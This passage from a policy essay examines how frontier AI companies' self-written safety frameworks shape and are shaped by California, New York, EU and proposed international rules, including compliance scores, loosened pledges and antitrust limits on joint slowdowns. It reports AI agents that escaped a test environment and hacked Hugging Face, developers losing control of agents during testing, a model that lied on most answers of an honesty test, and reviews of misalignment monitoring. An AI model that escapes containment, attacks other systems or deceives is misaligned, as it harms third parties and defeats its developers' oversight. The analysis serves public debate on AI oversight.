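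A European rule is now reflected in documents that people everywhere can read, but it has not yet led to much testing. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no tiers for it, though it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI has declared the whole document to be its framework under SB 53. Because the law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, California may also be able to enforce the promises in the document. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks as California defines them, and no court has ruled on the question.

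Developers' policies and the law continue to influence each other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's list of what companies' frameworks have in common. A new developer that fills in the template adopts European rules that regulators partly based on older developers' policies.

### Asking one government to accept another's rules

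A developer that faces several similar laws can ask one government to accept compliance with another's. When both governments agree to this, it is called mutual recognition. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI proposed a one-sided version in a letter to Newsom. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

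The request was reasonable because the Code covers most of what SB 53 covers and often requires more. Testing the same model twice for two regulators would take up scarce specialists' time without making anyone safer. But California would have lost the public disclosure its law requires. SB 53 makes every large developer publish its framework, while under the Code developers send theirs to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where it helps to assess or reduce risk. California would also have treated signing the Code as proof of compliance, which the EU itself does not do.

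California did not accept the EU Code in place of its own law, SB 53. The law lets developers follow other rules instead only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal, at least as strict, and designated by the state's emergency office.

The states have reduced the duplication mainly by copying one another. New York replaced its definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, like California's, and in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects this to ease compliance across states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan built their draft federal bill of June 2026 around the same elements, and it would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Similar rules let a developer use one framework in several places, but each government keeps its own deadlines and enforcement powers.

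### What SB 813 provides

California came closer to recognising outside assessments in SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final version dropped two earlier provisions. One would have given developers that passed such a body's checks a defence against some lawsuits. The other, which was still in the bill in January 2026 according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*, would have created a standing state commission.

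The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, gives the work to California's existing Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. An organisation may charge market rates to the developer it assesses, but its fee may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can show it to a jury but cannot rely on it to end the lawsuit.

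Two clauses deal with duplication. The agency must try to align its criteria with existing audit standards, and must where practicable accept reports and audits that a company prepared for "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere. An audit for Illinois or an evaluation for the EU could qualify if it also satisfies California's own requirements. The second clause applies only to the verification scheme, so a developer must still publish a framework and report incidents under SB 53.

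An Illinois law may make California's scheme useful. Illinois's compulsory audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day as the California agency's deadline. Illinois also requires auditors to be independent and forbids fees that depend on the findings, so one firm could probably qualify in both states. A developer could then use a single audit to meet its duty in Illinois and keep it as evidence for any lawsuit in California.

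## Whether company-set standards raise or lower safety

Three US states and the EU have based rules on policies that frontier developers wrote for themselves. Optimists expect this to raise safety standards, because rivals copy a company's strong policy, legislators turn it into law, and the slowest companies then have to follow. Pessimists expect standards to fall, because the law only requires what companies already do and each company relaxes its standards when its rivals do. A third view, which fits much of the evidence from privacy law, is that paperwork spreads worldwide but protections hold only where someone enforces them.

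Optimists about company-set standards are right that other developers copied Anthropic's 2023 policy and that legislators drew on the resulting policies. It is harder to establish whether the slowest companies improved and whether the leaders kept their promises.

### How companies scored on voluntary promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public record against a rubric. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

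Companies that had made similar promises behaved very differently. The White House had set up no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise. The scores for how well companies kept their promises also depend on public information, so a secretive company that kept its word would still score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a newer set of grades. In July, a panel of outside experts graded nine companies for the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) puts its score at 2.66, where a B− starts at 2.7. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

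Companies did better at writing safety frameworks than at preparing for the most extreme risks that justify them. The best grade for frameworks was a B−, but the best for "existential safety", which covers that preparation, was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed that category.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice was evidently not enough to bring a company up to the standard of its rivals. Mistral signed the whole Code and ranked last, while Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth place to fourth. These results do not prove the Code useless, because the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until a month after the grades came out.

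xAI is a better test of whether laggards follow. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, replaced it with a fuller one in August, and later adapted that to California's law and the EU Code, yet it fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest index. The index rewards disclosure, with ten of its indicators on information sharing, so it may understate what some companies do internally. Even so, xAI's record fits the paperwork account better than the optimists' one.

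### Policies that companies loosened or tightened

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Most of these companies are among those with the best grades, as the pessimists would predict.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
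|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; reserved the right to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Looser |
| August 2025 | xAI | Replaced placeholders with a policy that included a numerical limit on dishonesty | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | Looser |
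| May 2026 | OpenAI | Published a second framework, for legal purposes, that adds tiers for loss of control | Tighter on paper |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Gave outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own risk staff | Tighter |

Anthropic's change in February attracted the most criticism because its original policy had been the strictest. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said more simply that Anthropic could not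 bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies and has a stake in finding faults. The quotations are still strong evidence for the pessimists, because they come from people who wanted the policy to work.

OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision in a footnote.

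A company can also keep its policy but interpret it narrowly. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. The next model in Gallagher's account lied 49% of the time.

Google had promised new evaluations for updates with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and at first cited the earlier model's evaluations. It later told the Midas Project that it had run additional evaluations.

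### Why a developer struggles to be careful alone

In a hypothetical example of how competition affects company safety promises, two developers each earn $10 billion a year. Three months of extra safety testing would cost each of them $0.5 billion if both did it. If only one did, it would lose $2 billion and its rival would gain $1.5 billion in sales. Each developer that skips the tests also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs both developers an expected $0.6 billion each through lost trust and emergency regulation. Either developer therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but each would earn $9.5 billion if both tested and only $8.8 billion if both skipped.

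| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | −$0.5 billion | −$2.6 billion |
| First developer skips | +$0.9 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Each developer is $1.4 billion better off if it skips testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it, and each ends up $0.7 billion worse off than if both had tested.

A fine changes a decision to skip testing only if the developer expects to pay more than $1.4 billion. Neither California's $1 million maximum nor the EU's 3% of turnover, which is $300 million in this example, is close to that amount. A court order to hand over the $1.5 billion gain would work better, because it would leave a developer that skipped testing with a loss of $0.6 billion. That is slightly worse than the result of testing, provided the rival tested.

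The example also makes OpenAI's clause about rivals seem less like a loophole. These companies compete year after year, so a developer has less to gain from a careless release if it knows its rivals will do the same. This works only if the companies can see each other's safeguards, which they mostly cannot.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its own models. In October, METR reviewed the section of the August 2026 report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause it. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called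 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff much wider access to its internal systems in the same month and had no veto over their published risk analysis.

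Wider access did not make all the evidence public. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a fair worry, since publishing a company's research methods could speed up the race that its safety policy is meant to manage. But the redactions also mean that the public now has to trust METR's account instead of Anthropic's.

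METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes since the previous report. So the company chooses the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can revise it between reports, while outside reviewers can publicly disagree but cannot overrule it.

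### Alleged breaches of SB 53

SB 53 was supposed to make such promises binding. The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework tied that rating to protections against a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only when the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

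A company that writes its own rules can thus gain from writing them badly. The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of also breaking the company's separate legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes three alleged breaches: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for these models under the legal framework, but had assessed them under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied.

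The framework's wording leaves OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". A court would have to decide whether this wording covers the three releases without published tiers. No court has ruled on the allegations. If California proved all three allegations and a judge imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

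### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

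OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, then asked for a stronger law. It wanted California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert quoted by Fortune thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives could be real. The episode gives the optimists some support, because a failure led a company to ask for a rule that would also bind its rivals.

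California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

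The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. In the invented example above, giving up profits is the remedy that could outweigh the gain from skipping tests.

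OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, as well as stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The suit matters for company standards because Bonta alleges, in part, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If that argument succeeds, a state can enforce a company's safety promises through ordinary consumer law, even if the AI statute doesn't cover them. This could affect companies that don't train models. If the Toronto group sold its hiring tool to other employers, advertised that it tests every new version for bias before release and then skipped a test, a regulator could call the advertisement deceptive.

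The complaint also changes the third account, that companies extend their paperwork across countries but keep protections local. According to Bonta, OpenAI built safeguards into the models it released but omitted or removed them during training and testing. If so, the safeguards protected customers in every country but not the companies exposed to the experiments. For frontier developers, differences in protection between released and unreleased models may matter more than differences between countries.

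### Who should set the level of risk

Defenders of company standards argue that companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California passed SB 53, and a company can revise a policy in weeks. Defenders also argue that developers know most about their own systems. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53 may benefit from prescribing so little, because the technology changes too fast for officials to write good technical rules.

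In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) propose letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having government check it. They reason that acting too early can entrench bad rules and acting too late can leave people exposed. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that handles incident reports, and one of its advisers, Ball, has joined OpenAI. People with this expertise move between companies and government, which makes the arrangement workable but harder to keep independent.

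Company standards can also protect people whose governments have no AI law. When a developer makes a model refuse to help with weapons, the refusal applies in Canada as well as in California.

Critics answer that nobody chose these companies to decide how much danger the public should accept. An executive in San Francisco who sets a threshold for biological weapons also sets it for people in Lagos. The company can also withdraw the threshold, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept lower returns.

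Part of this dispute disappears if measuring what a model can do is separated from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Developers and evaluators are best placed to do the measuring, which is technical work. How much risk to accept is a political choice, and a legislature can make it in a sentence without knowing how the tests work. New York's legislators tried to do this with a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, but they dropped it before the final version of the bill.

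Gallagher proposes following the model of American accounting. A nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies do not write the rules that their auditors apply. California's new scheme for independent verification organisations is a small step towards this. But Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its own compliance framework to be easy to meet, and so would probably pass an audit against it.

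Companies also influence the laws meant to regulate them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill and finds it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no bill at all, because it would have displaced so much state law. A federal statute of that kind could set a maximum for standards as well as a minimum.

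### When rivals agree to slow down

If competition keeps individual developers from being careful, they could agree to take precautions together, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to produce less is a standard example. Each company can still decide on its own to slow down.

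On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces what customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

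The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer argues that private deals between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI. This is a legal version of the critics' complaint about legitimacy.

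The plaintiffs' weak point is proving an agreement, because rivals who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and courts require more than similar behaviour. If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, safety would be a doubtful defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be in a stronger legal position if they agreed only on how to test a model and left each company to decide when to release it.

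Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until regulators issue that guidance, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their chief executives from discussing a joint pause, whatever its merits.

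### The proposed Manchester Compact

A law that requires every developer to test avoids the antitrust problem because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. But a national law does not bind developers in other countries, which is why OpenAI's Sam Altman called in September for an international treaty on slowing AI that would include China.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader and less strict "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

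Company standards have proved weakest on disclosure and independent checks. A compact could also give those standards the public mandate they lack and extend them to countries with no AI law. But it is still a proposal, G20 declarations do not bind their signatories, and the US administration opposes strict AI rules. If negotiators start from what companies already publish, the pessimists' objection to SB 53 would apply to the compact too. The compact's effect would depend largely on whether independent checkers could publish their findings without a company's permission. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain will probably begin negotiations without a general AI law.
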